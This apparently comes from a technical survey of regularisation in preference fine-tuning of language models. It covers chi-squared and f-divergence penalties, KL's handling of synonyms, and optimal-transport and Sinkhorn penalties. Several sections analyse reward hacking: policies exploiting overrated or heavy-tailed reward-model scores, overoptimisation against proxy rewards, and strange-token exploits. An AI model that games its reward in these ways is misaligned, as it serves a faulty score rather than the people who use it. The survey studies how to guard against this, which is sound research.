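These 2023 results are suggestive at most. Values of β are not comparable across divergences, and the table has one row per divergence with no sweep over β, so a reverse KL run with another β might reach the same mix of accuracy and variety. In addition, the measures of variety all count words. Twenty-five paraphrases of one answer would score as varied, so a higher distinct-2 may not mean that the model can express a wider range of things.

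Wang and colleagues also proved that fine-tuning can't increase a model's calibration error by more than 2√(2·KL) on average. Calibration error is at most 1, and the bound reaches 1 at a KL of 0.125 nats, so it is uninformative for runs with a larger KL.

### Chi-squared preference optimisation

Huang and colleagues start from the question of how far one can trust a reward model away from its training data. Suppose its mean squared error on the reference's answers is ε². Its average error on the policy's answers is the reference's average of u times the absolute error. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most

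√C · ε, where C = average of u² under the reference = average of u under the policy

C is the coverage coefficient, which equals one plus the chi-squared divergence in the table above. (Huang and colleagues define chi-squared with an extra factor of ½.) Penalising chi-squared therefore penalises the quantity that limits the reward model's error.

KL can be small when C is large. Suppose the reference produces a particular response once in a million samples, the policy produces it 1% of the time, and the other responses keep their relative probabilities. KL is then only 0.08 nats, but C is 101, so the bound on the reward model's error on the policy's responses is ten times its error on the reference's responses.

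Chi-squared alone fails the f-DPO condition at zero, so Huang and colleagues add KL to it. The mixed penalty has f(u) = ½(u − 1)² + u log u and f′(u) = u + log u. Their method, χPO, replaces log u in DPO with u + log u and limits the size of the resulting difference. The KL term is needed only to keep probabilities above zero, so it can have any positive weight without affecting the guarantee.

For large ratios, the term u dominates log u, which changes the best policy substantially. If rewards lie between 0 and R, a response's probability can grow by a factor of up to about exp(R/β) under KL, but only about 1 + R/β under the mixed penalty. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, these factors are about 22,000 and 11.

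In return, χPO has a better guarantee than DPO. With n human comparisons, its expected true reward falls short of any given policy's by at most an amount proportional to √(C*/n), where C* is that policy's coverage coefficient. The corresponding guarantee for DPO depends instead on the largest coverage coefficient of any policy the model could represent, which can be enormous. χPO can therefore compete with any policy the data cover well, even if the data don't cover the others.

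An example from the paper has four possible responses. A safe one has reference probability ½ and reward ½. Two rare ones have probability 1/(2n) each, one with a true reward of 1 and the other 0. The remaining response is common and has reward 0. With about 14% probability, neither rare response appears in the data, so the reward model has no basis for telling which is good. If it picks the wrong one, with n at 10,000 and β at 0.054, DPO's solution gives the bad rare response a probability of 50%, while χPO's gives it 0.05% and puts nearly all the probability on the safe response. A larger β would prevent this error, but DPO would then move too little towards good responses when the reward model is right. Huang and colleagues prove, with a more elaborate construction, that no value of β solves this problem for DPO.

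The guarantee assumes that people's preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the model being trained can represent the best regularised policy. The constant in front grows as exp(2R), and the ideal β depends on quantities that nobody knows in advance. For preferences that can form a cycle (A over B, B over C, C over A), the same paper proves that no algorithm can have a guarantee of this kind.

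Huang and colleagues tested χPO on summaries of Reddit posts, with Pythia-1b as the model and GPT-4o as the judge. The figures are win rates against a fixed baseline, averaged over three runs.

| β | Passes over the data | χPO (%) | DPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 | 50.3 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 | 3.4 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

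The best scores of the two methods differ by less than their margins of error (±1.3 and ±2.1), so a developer who tunes DPO well would gain little from χPO here. However, a bad choice of β or too much training does far less damage with χPO. Some of that difference must come from stronger regularisation overall, since χPO adds a second penalty to the one DPO already has at the same β.

### How far a rare answer can rise

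The formula r = β · f′(u) + λ gives the best policy under each penalty. The table applies it, with β = 0.1, to the two examples used earlier for KL. The first is the choice between answers A and B, which have reference probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 and rewards 1 and 2. The second is the hard problem that the reference policy solves once in a million attempts.

| Penalty | Probability left for A | Chance of solving the hard problem |
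|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 0.0002 | 2% |
| Forward KL | 0.08 | 90% |
| α = 0.5 | 0.03 | 96% |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.00003 | over 99.9% |
| Chi-squared | 0 | 6 in a million |
| Chi-squared mixed with KL | 0.02 | 9 in a million |

Forward KL leaves a fair share of the probability on the second-best answer, consistent with its reputation for preserving variety. It also lets the rare correct solution become 900,000 times more likely, because −log u heavily penalises cutting an answer's probability to near zero but barely penalises raising it. Chi-squared has the opposite weighting, so it almost entirely prevents the correct solution from becoming more likely.

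This matters for training reasoning models, where the developer wants to amplify rare successes. If a program checks answers without error, chi-squared would be a handicap because it strongly penalises large increases in an answer's probability. If the reward comes from a model fitted to human preferences, a very high-scoring answer that the reference almost never gives may well be an exploit, and forward KL would let the policy adopt it. No choice of f can distinguish a new proof from a new exploit if they are equally rare and equally rewarded, because they have the same ratio.

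The figures are for exact optima. Whatever the penalty, a real training run must sample the one-in-a-million solution before it can reinforce it.

### Theory for models that collect new comparisons

The χPO guarantee concerns a fixed dataset. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) analyses the online setting, where the policy generates new answers during training and people compare them. It covers every f that meets the f-DPO condition and gives two algorithms. The first adds a bonus to the estimated reward of answers for which the data provide little information. The second avoids calculating this bonus, which takes a lot of computation, and instead samples more often the answers whose probability would change most if the reward estimate were slightly off.

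For the bonus algorithm, the total shortfall over T rounds grows as log T, the same order earlier work established for reverse KL. For the sampling algorithm, the shortfall of the final policy shrinks as 1/T. The choice of f affects only the constants. The main constant is the largest value of 1/(u · f″(u)), where f″ is the second derivative of f. This expression measures how strongly an error in the reward changes the logarithm of a response's probability. For reverse KL, it equals 1 at every ratio u. For chi-squared mixed with KL, which Wu and colleagues write as (u − 1)² + u log u, it equals 1/(1 + 2u), which is always below 1. For forward KL, it equals u, so the bound gets worse as the policy makes rare answers common.

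Wu and colleagues ran their experiments on a simulated problem with ten possible actions and a reward linear in 25 features, not on language models. Both algorithms converged, the sampling one faster, and plain sampling from the current policy did nearly as well. The mixed penalty had smaller shortfalls than reverse KL, in line with the constants. However, each shortfall is measured against the best policy under that penalty's own objective. A smaller shortfall therefore means that training gets close to its target sooner, but it doesn't show whether that target is a better model.

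### The gradient of an f-divergence penalty

f-DPO and χPO need no reinforcement learning. A trainer who wants another f inside PPO has to turn the divergence into a penalty on each sampled token, and the obvious way of doing so is wrong for every divergence in the table except reverse KL.

For a single next-token distribution p with reference q, differentiating the divergence D with respect to the model's parameters gives

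∇D = Σ q(i) · f′(u) · ∇p(i)/q(i) = Σ f′(u) · ∇p(i) = Σ p(i) · f′(u) · ∇log p(i)

The last step uses ∇p = p · ∇log p to write the gradient as an average under the policy. Reinforcement learning uses the same form, with each sampled token's ∇log p multiplied by its reward, so the penalty on a sampled token must be β · f′(u). Adding a constant to the penalty doesn't change the average gradient, because the average of ∇log p under the policy is zero.

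The tempting alternative starts from the fact that the divergence is also the policy's average of f(u)/u, so it looks natural to subtract β · f(u)/u from the reward. The value is right on average. But PPO treats rewards as fixed numbers, whereas f(u)/u itself changes when the policy does. The gradient that PPO follows lacks the term

Σ p(i) · ( f′(u) − f(u)/u ) · ∇log p(i)

For reverse KL, f(u)/u is log u and f′(u) is log u + 1, so the bracket is the constant 1 and the missing term is zero. Requiring the bracket to be constant gives a simple differential equation, whose only solutions with f(1) = 0 are multiples of u log u. The common practice of subtracting β · log u is therefore correct for reverse KL, but the reason doesn't apply to any other f.

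With forward KL, the error can turn a bonus into a deduction. The correct penalty is −β/u, which is a bonus of β/u and is large for tokens that the policy underuses. The alternative adds β · log(u)/u to the reward. For a token that the policy uses a tenth as often as the reference does, this gives −23β instead of +10β, so the policy learns to use the token even less. Close to the reference, the alternative gives a small bonus to a token with a ratio of 1.1 and a small deduction to one with a ratio of 0.9, so small departures grow.

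Policy A shows the same fault with other divergences. A penalty should raise the probability of "cat" and lower that of "kitten". The table gives each token's reward minus the policy's average reward, in units of β. A positive number means that training raises the token's probability. (For total variation, f′ counts as zero at u = 1.)

| Divergence | "cat" with f(u)/u | "kitten" with f(u)/u | "cat" with f′(u) | "kitten" with f′(u) |
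|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | +5.10 | −0.57 | +5.10 | −0.57 |
| Forward KL | −45.90 | +2.43 | +16.00 | −0.94 |
| Jensen–Shannon | −7.75 | +0.35 | +2.63 | −0.21 |
| α = 0.5 | −17.56 | +0.80 | +7.22 | −0.54 |
| Total variation | −7.20 | +0.33 | +0.90 | −0.10 |
| Chi-squared | −1.51 | −1.51 | +28.99 | −4.89 |

With f(u)/u, four of the six divergences push policy A further from the reference. Chi-squared lowers the probability of both words and raises the probability of "dog" and "table" instead.

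In a response of many tokens, each token also influences which prefixes come later. The right penalty for that effect is the size of the later divergences, which f(u)/u estimates without bias. A trainer should therefore penalise a token by f′(u) at its own position and by f(u)/u at the positions after it. Under reverse KL, log u can be used for both.

The error may affect published comparisons. Wang and colleagues ran PPO with the penalty in the reward, and the penalty formulas in their appendix work out to f(u)/u. Training was unstable for forward KL and Jensen–Shannon. They attributed this to the wide range of the penalty's values, which makes the expected reward hard to predict. That may be part of the cause, but a penalty with the wrong sign would also destabilise training. Forward KL, Jensen–Shannon and the α-divergences did better when the divergence was a separate term in the loss,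 which is consistent with both explanations. Na and colleagues also write the penalty for their f-divergence baselines as f(u)/u, so a baseline's poor score may be due to its gradient rather than its divergence.

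## What KL registers of meaning, and what it gains by ignoring similarity

Policies A and B tie because the reference gives "kitten" and "table" the same probability, 0.05. A well-trained model would be unlikely to do so when asked what is in a picture of a small cat. Suppose it gives "cat" a probability of 0.85, "kitten" 0.12, "dog" 0.029 and "table" 0.001. The KL divergence is 1.43 nats if a policy swaps the probabilities of "cat" and "kitten", and 5.73 nats if it swaps those of "cat" and "table". The formula still compares each token's probability only with that same token's probability under the reference, but the penalty for the near-synonym is now a quarter of the penalty for the error.

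### Reference probabilities as a stand-in for similarity

Splitting the logarithm in the KL formula shows where the difference comes from:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(i) · log [ 1/q(i) ] − H(p)

Here H(p) is the policy's entropy, which measures how evenly it spreads its probability. log [1/q(i)] is the surprisal of token i under the reference, and it is large when the reference gives the token a low probability. Neither exchange changes the entropy, so the gap between 1.43 and 5.73 nats comes entirely from surprisal.

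A policy that always answers with the same word has zero entropy, so its KL is the surprisal of that word under the reference: 0.16 nats for "cat", 2.12 for "kitten", 3.54 for "dog" and 6.91 for "table". Most readers would rank the four answers in the same order by how close they are in meaning to "cat". The reference learned its probabilities from text in which people call a small cat a kitten but not a table, and the KL penalty reflects that usage.

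This is all consistent with KL's invariance under relabelling. KL reflects meaning only to the extent that the reference's probabilities do, and the example in which policies A and B tie is an unfavourable case for it.

### Likely words and similar words

Surprisal measures how improbable a word is under the reference policy, not how close it is in meaning to the expected word. The table lists five exchanges of probability, and its last column gives the reward advantage that makes each exchange optimal when β is 0.1.

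| Exchange | Reference probabilities | KL (nats) | Reward advantage needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "cat" and "kitten" | 0.85 and 0.12 | 1.43 | 0.39 |
| "cat" and "table" | 0.85 and 0.001 | 5.73 | 1.35 |
| "cat" and "moggy" | 0.85 and 0.0001 | 7.69 | 1.81 |
| American and British spelling, one choice per response | 0.95 and 0.05 | 2.65 | 0.59 |
| "yes" and "no" | 0.55 and 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.06 |

"Moggy" is an informal British word for a cat. It is closer in meaning to "cat" than "kitten" is, but KL penalises a shift towards "moggy" more than a shift towards "table" because "moggy" is rarer.

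The last row is more worrying. The reference is split almost evenly on a question, with a probability of 0.55 for "yes" and 0.40 for "no", and the policy swaps these probabilities. The penalty is less than a fiftieth of the penalty for a change of spelling. The rest of the response needn't add to it, because both models can follow each answer with the same supporting arguments. An error of 0.06 in the reward model is enough to make "no" the policy's more likely answer.

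A low KL penalty for reversing an answer can be useful. When the reference policy gives opposing answers substantial probability, a developer wants the reward to determine which one the trained policy favours, and a penalty that discouraged every change of meaning would also discourage corrections. But when the reward is wrong, the same low penalty offers almost no protection against a reversed answer.

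### Tokens that move together in training

A model's architecture also ties similar tokens together, whatever the penalty. For each prefix, the model computes an internal vector h. It scores token i by the dot product of h with the token's output embedding e(i), and converts the scores into probabilities. If a training step changes h by δ, the log-odds between tokens i and j change by

δ · ( e(i) − e(j) )

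This is small when the two embeddings are close, unless δ is large.

In a toy vocabulary with two-dimensional embeddings, "happy" is at (1, 0), "glad" at (0.9, 0.3) and "copper" at (−0.2, 1), with probabilities 0.40, 0.40 and 0.20. A step that moves the hidden state h by (1, 0), the direction of "happy", raises the probability of "happy" to 0.49. It also raises "glad" to 0.44, though that word received no reward, and lowers "copper" to 0.07.

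When synonyms move together like this, the odds between them stay close to the reference's, so KL has little harmless rewording to penalise. But the geometry doesn't guarantee this, because training also changes the embeddings, and a large enough δ can separate any two tokens whose embeddings differ. Opposites can have close embeddings too, in which case "yes" and "no" would also tend to move together.

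*MixSD* (2026), a paper on teaching new facts to a trained model, proposes the related hypothesis that a model can learn tokens it already considers likely with little change to its parameters, while unlikely tokens force changes that disrupt its earlier behaviour. The size of the training signal only roughly fits this hypothesis. In supervised training, the gradient on the target token's logit is proportional to one minus the token's probability, which is 0.15 for "cat" but 0.88 for "kitten" and 0.999 for "table". By size alone, learning "kitten" would be nearly as disruptive as learning "table". If the hypothesis is right about these two words, most of the difference in disruption must come from the direction of the change.

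### What a trainer gains

KL doesn't require anyone to decide which tokens are alike, so mistakes in that decision can't distort the penalty. The log-ratios of sampled tokens give an unbiased but noisy estimate of it. Summing over the whole vocabulary at each prefix reduces the noise. Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues (2025) trained a Norwegian model this way in *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges*. They report that the extra computation is negligible and that they no longer needed a separate term to keep the policy's entropy up.

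The gradient still needs care. Suppose a trainer puts log u into the loss and differentiates it. The gradient for each sampled token is ∇log p, whose average under the policy is zero, so on average the penalty does nothing. The alternative 1/u − 1 + log u has the average gradient

Σ p(i) · (1 − 1/u) · ∇log p(i) = −Σ q(i) · ∇log p(i)

which is the gradient of forward KL, not reverse KL. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) examines several losses of this kind and finds that they don't produce the intended gradient. It calls the regularisation that results incidental, and warns that it works poorly when the KL is large. Subtracting β · log u from the reward avoids the problem.

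The KL-regularised objective also has a closed-form optimum, the exponentially tilted reference, from which DPO is derived. For tasks where answers are either right or wrong, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) prove in *RL's Razor* that the always-correct policy with the smallest KL from the reference is the reference restricted to its correct answers. One can sample from this policy by drawing answers from the reference and discarding the wrong ones. Its KL is the natural log of one over the reference's success rate, or 1.39 nats if the reference is right a quarter of the time. Correct answers keep their relative odds, so the trainer doesn't need to know which are paraphrases.

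Thanks to the chain rule, the trainer can also penalise each token where it occurs, without comparing whole responses.

Finally, KL rules out text that has zero probability under the reference and makes extremely improbable text almost as hard to adopt. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) searched for token sequences that a reward model would overrate. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for the chat model's ordinary answers, but its log-probability under the chat model was about −1,340. A policy that used the sequence 1% of the time would raise its average reward by only about 0.02, and its KL from the chat model would be 13.35 nats. Under optimal transport, by contrast, the penalty for a token cannot exceed the greatest distance in the cost matrix.

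### How well KL guards against a faulty reward

KL has a mixed record against less outlandish exploits. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how far a policy can drift before a faulty reward starts to harm it. Human ratings were too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to supply the preferences. They trained smaller proxy models on its choices between pairs of answers, trained policies against the proxies, and scored the results with the gold model.

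The gold score rose at first and then fell as the KL from the starting model grew. With d for the square root of the KL, it followed the curve

d · (a − b · log d)

where a and b are fitted constants. The curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1), and further training beyond that point makes the answers worse.

Gao and colleagues ran most of this training without a KL penalty. When they added one, it raised the proxy score at a given KL but did not measurably improve the gold score. The penalty also made training level off sooner, much as stopping early would have. They caution that these results may be sensitive to the training settings.

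Gao and colleagues also compared reinforcement learning with best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one that scores highest. The KL of best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, or 5.9 nats for a thousand answers. Reinforcement learning used far more KL to reach the same improvement, so an amount of KL that is safe for one method may be wasteful or harmful for another. They point out that some changes to a policy add KL without affecting either score, while small, well-aimed changes can alter its behaviour a great deal and add little KL. The spelling and yes/no examples are extreme cases of these two kinds of change.

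*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later fitted the same curve to DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score, and the curve described them well too. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi worked with a policy of only 410 million parameters. In each round they collected new preferences on its latest answers, refitted the reward model and retrained the policy. Over-optimisation shrank from round to round, and pooling the data from all rounds worked best, but some remained after four rounds under every set-up.

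How much KL a developer can afford depends on how much preference data there is. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive the relation from a simple model in which the true rewards of different responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For any positive t, a policy at a KL of K nats can improve on the reference by at most

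K/t + tσ²/2

The bound is tightest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K), so quadrupling the KL can at most double the improvement. The amount of data also limits the improvement, because M comparisons cover at most 2M responses, and the best of that many draws is only about σ√(2 log 2M) above the average. KL beyond roughly log M therefore brings no further improvement, and ten times the data supports only 2.3 nats more KL.

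This form fitted their experiments closely (R² between 0.97 and 0.99), which used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. Like KL, the theory ignores similarity, since it treats the rewards of two paraphrases as unrelated. That may matter little here, because if every response had ten paraphrases with equal rewards, the number of distinct responses would be ten times smaller, but its logarithm would drop by only 2.3.

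The assumption about the normal distribution matters much more. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the reward has a heavy tail under the reference, a policy can reach any average reward while its KL stays arbitrarily close to zero.

For example, suppose the reward model's score for an answer from the reference policy exceeds t with probability 1/t². One answer in a hundred million then scores above 10,000. A policy that raises the share of such answers to one in a thousand adds about 20 to its average reward, with a KL of 0.01 nats. Raising the share of answers that score above a million to one in a hundred thousand also adds about 20, with a KL of 0.00015 nats. If the scores followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a KL of 0.01 nats could add no more than 0.15.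 When errors in the reward model cause the extreme scores, the extra reward brings users no benefit.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that the true quality of the best policy grows without bound as β shrinks, provided that error and true quality are independent, both have light tails, and quality has no upper limit. They examined two open reward models and found scores that mostly looked normally distributed, though one test was ambiguous. They doubt that errors are independent of quality in practice, and conclude that KL regularisation cannot fully explain RLHF's success. A reward with an upper limit prevents the heavy-tailed failure, but a bounded transport penalty would not, since moving a thousandth of the probability adds at most a thousandth of the maximum penalty.

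### KL and forgetting

The strongest evidence for ignoring similarity comes from research on forgetting. The R² of 0.96 given earlier for the link between KL and forgetting was measured on a small image classifier. Shenfeld and colleagues trained it on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, then fine-tuned it on the digits alone and tested how much it forgot about clothing. The new task was to tell even digits from odd ones, and any even digit counted as a correct label for an even number. The labels 2 and 8 were therefore interchangeable for a picture of a 4, much as two paraphrases are interchangeable answers to a question.

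Supervised fine-tuning on an arbitrary choice among the correct labels caused far more forgetting than reinforcement learning, which let the model keep its own preferences. Fine-tuning on the correct labels closest in KL to the original model caused the least forgetting. Any even digit counted as correct, so a penalty that treated interchangeable labels as identical would have ignored the shifts that accompanied the forgetting.

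The classifier also allowed a comparison of KL with other measures of change:

| Measure of change | R² with forgetting |
|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL | 0.93 |
| Total variation | 0.80 |
| Euclidean distance between output distributions | 0.56 |
| Change in internal activations | 0.52 to 0.55 |
| Change in weights | 0.34 to 0.58 |

Forward KL predicts forgetting best, while the usual penalty is reverse KL, though the two are nearly equal here. The comparison includes no distance based on output similarity, so such a measure might predict forgetting as well. For language models with 3 billion parameters, trained on mathematics, science questions and tool use, the R² was 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues say that they can't explain the mechanism and that the link is untested on the largest models.

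Other studies give less uniform results. *GFT* (2026) finds the same order among methods, with supervised fine-tuning producing the most KL and the most forgetting, and GRPO little of either. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) compares GRPO with a method that changes a model's weights at random and moves towards the changes that score well. KL correlated closely with forgetting under the random method but not at all under GRPO. Since the GRPO runs had a KL penalty and drifted several orders of magnitude less, they may have varied too little for a correlation to appear.

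Even if KL predicts forgetting well, penalising it may not reduce forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a policy using GRPO without a KL penalty, and it still stayed close to the starting model. They attribute this to the policy learning from its own samples, so that each update only reweights answers it already gives. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) tested the penalty's effect directly by running GRPO with the KL coefficient β at 0.05 and at zero. Both settings caused about the same amount of forgetting for the same gain on the new task, except in Llama models trained to follow instructions.

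A KL penalty can also fail in supervised training. Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, taught models new facts from documents. The models lost about as much ability in mathematics, coding and instruction-following with a KL penalty as without one. The paper's own method instead uses KL as the main objective. The model is given each sentence without the preceding text and trained to match the predictions the original model makes with that text. One 7-billion-parameter model trained this way lost less than 5 points in each of instruction-following and mathematics, compared with nearly 15 and over 25 respectively under ordinary fine-tuning.

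Part of the disagreement may come from which prompts the trainer uses to compute the KL. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that average performance on the old task's prompts can fall by at most the range of the reward times √(KL/2), where KL is computed on those prompts and totalled over a response. For a reward between 0 and 1, the bound becomes useless at 2 nats, which a response of 100 tokens reaches at 0.02 nats per token. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), most of 48 fine-tuning set-ups had a KL between 0.02 and 0.3 nats per token, and helpfulness collapsed only above that range. Models therefore keep far more of their abilities than the bound guarantees.

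*Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that a KL penalty on replayed earlier data prevents forgetting better than ordinary training on the same data. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) combined a KL penalty with replay of data resembling the original training text. With β at 0.01, forgetting almost disappeared, but the models learned the new material slightly less well. With β at 0.001, the penalty alone reduced forgetting substantially without slowing the new learning.

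## Optimal transport: charging for how far probability moves between tokens

To penalise a shift from "cat" to "kitten" less than an equal shift from "cat" to "table", a trainer has to include the distances between tokens in the penalty. Optimal transport does this by multiplying the amount of probability moved by the distance it moves. The trainer supplies the distances, and the penalty is the smallest total that can turn the reference's distribution into the policy's.

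### Couplings, costs and the Wasserstein distance

The distances form a cost matrix C, in which C(i, j) is the cost of moving one unit of probability between tokens i and j. The four-token example can use these costs:

| | cat | kitten | dog | table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| kitten | 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| dog | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.0 |
| table | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

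A plan for moving the probability is called a coupling. It is a table of non-negative numbers P(i, j), each giving the amount that starts at token j in the reference and ends at token i in the policy. Column j must add up to the reference probability q(j), and row i to the policy's probability p(i). Many couplings usually satisfy these conditions, and the Wasserstein distance is the cost of the cheapest:

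W(p, q) = minimum over couplings P of Σ P(i, j) · C(i, j)

For policy A, the optimal coupling moves 0.80 from "cat" to "kitten" and leaves the rest in place, for a transport cost of 0.80 × 0.2 = 0.16. This is the minimum, because 0.80 must leave "cat" and the cost per unit is at least 0.2 for every destination. For policy B, the same amount must move to "table", and the transport cost is 0.80. For the policy that favours "dog", it is 0.40. All three policies have a KL of 2.27 nats, and grouping "cat" with "kitten" did not separate "dog" from "table".

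Cuturi (2013) points out in *Sinkhorn Distances* that, among the classic ways to compare distributions, only transport has an adjustable cost matrix, and gives synonyms as an example of what it can handle. W is a true distance if the costs are symmetric, zero only from a token to itself, and never higher for a direct move than for a detour. W's sensitivity to meaning comes entirely from the cost matrix. If every move between different tokens cost 1, W would equal total variation, which is 0.80 for all three policies.

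### The best policy under a transport penalty

Suppose the model has one token left to choose and the reward r(i) depends only on that token. The trainer looks for the policy that maximises Σ p(i) · r(i) − β · W(p, q). Since W is itself a minimum over couplings, the trainer can choose the policy and the coupling together by maximising

Σ P(i, j) · [ r(i) − β · C(i, j) ]

The columns of P must still add up to the reference probabilities, but the row sums are the policy's probabilities, which are free to vary. Each column can therefore be solved separately by sending all of q(j) to the token i with the highest r(i) − β · C(i, j). Song, He and colleagues (2023) prove this result for general reinforcement learning in *Provably Convergent Policy Optimization via Metric-aware Trust Region Methods*, with the advantage (how much better an action is than the policy's average) in place of the reward.

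Let the rewards be 1.0 for "cat", 1.3 for "kitten", 0 for "dog" and 1.9 for "table", which the reward model overrates. With β at 1, the reward minus the moving cost is:

| Starting token | To cat | To kitten | To dog | To table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat (0.85) | 1.0 | **1.1** | −0.5 | 0.9 |
| kitten (0.05) | 0.8 | **1.3** | −0.5 | 0.9 |
| dog (0.05) | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0 | **0.9** |
| table (0.05) | 0 | 0.3 | −1.0 | **1.9** |

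The probability on "cat" moves to "kitten", and the probability on "dog" moves to "table", so the best policy gives "kitten" 0.90, "table" 0.10 and the other two words zero. Under a KL penalty, the same rewards produce a policy that stays near the reference and leaves every word with some probability. The next table lists the probabilities of "cat", "kitten", "dog" and "table", in that order, for several values of β.

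| β | Transport penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.84, 0.05, 0.04, 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.85, 0.10, 0, 0.05 | 0.84, 0.06, 0.03, 0.08 |
| 1 | 0, 0.90, 0, 0.10 | 0.80, 0.06, 0.02, 0.12 |
| 0.7 | 0, 0.05, 0, 0.95 | 0.76, 0.07, 0.01, 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.68, 0.07, 0.01, 0.24 |

Under the transport penalty, a token's probability moves all at once, so the optimum can concentrate on a few tokens. With β at 1, lowering the reward for "kitten" from 1.3 to 1.19 would move 85% of the probability back to "cat". KL responds gradually, and the reward of 1.3 only shortens the odds of "cat" against "kitten" from 17:1 to about 13:1.

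Near-synonyms are the most exposed to these jumps because the penalty for moving probability between them is so small. In this example, if the reward model prefers one wording by more than 0.2β, the optimal policy drops the other entirely. A trainer who adopts transport to let the model reword its answers freely might end up with a model that has only one way of saying each thing. Training usually stops well short of the exact optimum, which would soften the effect.

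The blocks also protect against small errors in the reward. Any difference in reward smaller than β times the cost has no effect, so at β = 3 the best policy is exactly the reference. Song and colleagues tested whether this helps with noisy estimates in Chain, a small simulated task. They updated the policy with either a Wasserstein or a KL limit and varied the number of samples behind each advantage estimate. KL did slightly better with 1,000 samples, and Wasserstein did better with 250 or 100. However, reward hacking usually involves large errors, which the blocks don't protect against.

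### A limit on the penalty

The penalty for moving a unit of probability is at most β times the largest entry in the cost matrix. If a token's reward exceeds every other token's reward by more than that, all the probability moves to it, however low its probability under the reference policy.

The example can be extended with a fifth token, a meaningless string with a reference probability of one in a billion and a moving cost of 1.0 from every other token. If the reward model mistakenly gives the string a reward of 3.0 and β is 1, moving probability to it yields 2.0 after the moving cost. This is better than even staying at "table", so the best policy always produces the string. Under KL, the same reward raises the string's probability to only about seven in a billion. Raising it to one half would take a reward of 21.8, plus another 2.3 for each further tenfold drop in the string's reference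 probability.

Raising β raises the limit equally for the string and for "table". The optimum under transport doesn't depend on how improbable a token was under the reference, so it can even give probability to tokens that had none. This is a serious weakness in a penalty whose main purpose is to guard against errors in the reward.

Limiting the KL also limits the Wasserstein distance, because

W ≤ largest cost × total variation ≤ largest cost × √(KL/2)

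If the largest transport cost between two tokens is 1, a KL below 0.02 nats keeps W below 0.1. But a small W doesn't limit the KL. If a policy matches the reference except that it moves a thousandth of the probability to a token the reference excludes, W is at most 0.001 and the KL is infinite.

The limit is looser over a whole response because each position adds its own penalty. The total for a hundred tokens can reach 100β, which may still outweigh the reward from an exploit made of strange tokens throughout. An exploit that needs only one strange token adds a penalty of at most β, provided that the policy then continues as the reference would.

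### The Sinkhorn distance

Finding the optimal coupling is a linear programming problem. According to Cuturi, the standard algorithms need on the order of d³ log d operations for d outcomes, and in 2013 a single comparison with a few hundred outcomes could take more than a few seconds. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the formula gives over 10¹⁵ operations, and training would require repeating this calculation at every position of every response.

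Cuturi's solution was to favour couplings that spread the probability out. The Sinkhorn distance adds an entropy term to the cost:

W_λ(p, q) = minimum over couplings P of Σ P(i, j) · C(i, j) − H(P)/λ

H(P) is the entropy −Σ P(i, j) · log P(i, j), and λ sets how little it counts. As λ grows, the solution approaches the cheapest coupling. (Cuturi's own version uses the entropy to select the coupling but then reports only the transport cost. Song and colleagues and Na and colleagues include the entropy in the value, as here.)

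With the entropy term, the best coupling has a simple form:

P(i, j) = u(i) · K(i, j) · v(j), where K(i, j) = exp(−λ · C(i, j))

Only the two lists of scaling factors, u and v, are unknown. The Sinkhorn algorithm finds them by correcting the rows and columns in turn:

1. Compute K from the costs and set every u(i) and v(j) to 1.
2. Set each u(i) to p(i) divided by Σ K(i, j) · v(j), summed over j. The rows now add up to the policy's probabilities.
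3. Set each v(j) to q(j) divided by Σ K(i, j) · u(i), summed over i. The columns now add up to the reference's probabilities, but the rows are slightly off again.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the factors stop changing.

For example, the vocabulary might contain only "cat" and "kitten", with reference probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, policy probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, a cost of 0.2 for moving between them, and λ = 10. After one round, the rows sum to 0.41 and 0.59 instead of 0.1 and 0.9. After two rounds they sum to 0.106 and 0.894, and after three they are correct to three decimal places. The final coupling moves 0.8002 from "cat" to "kitten" and 0.0002 back, whereas a minimum-cost plan would move nothing back.

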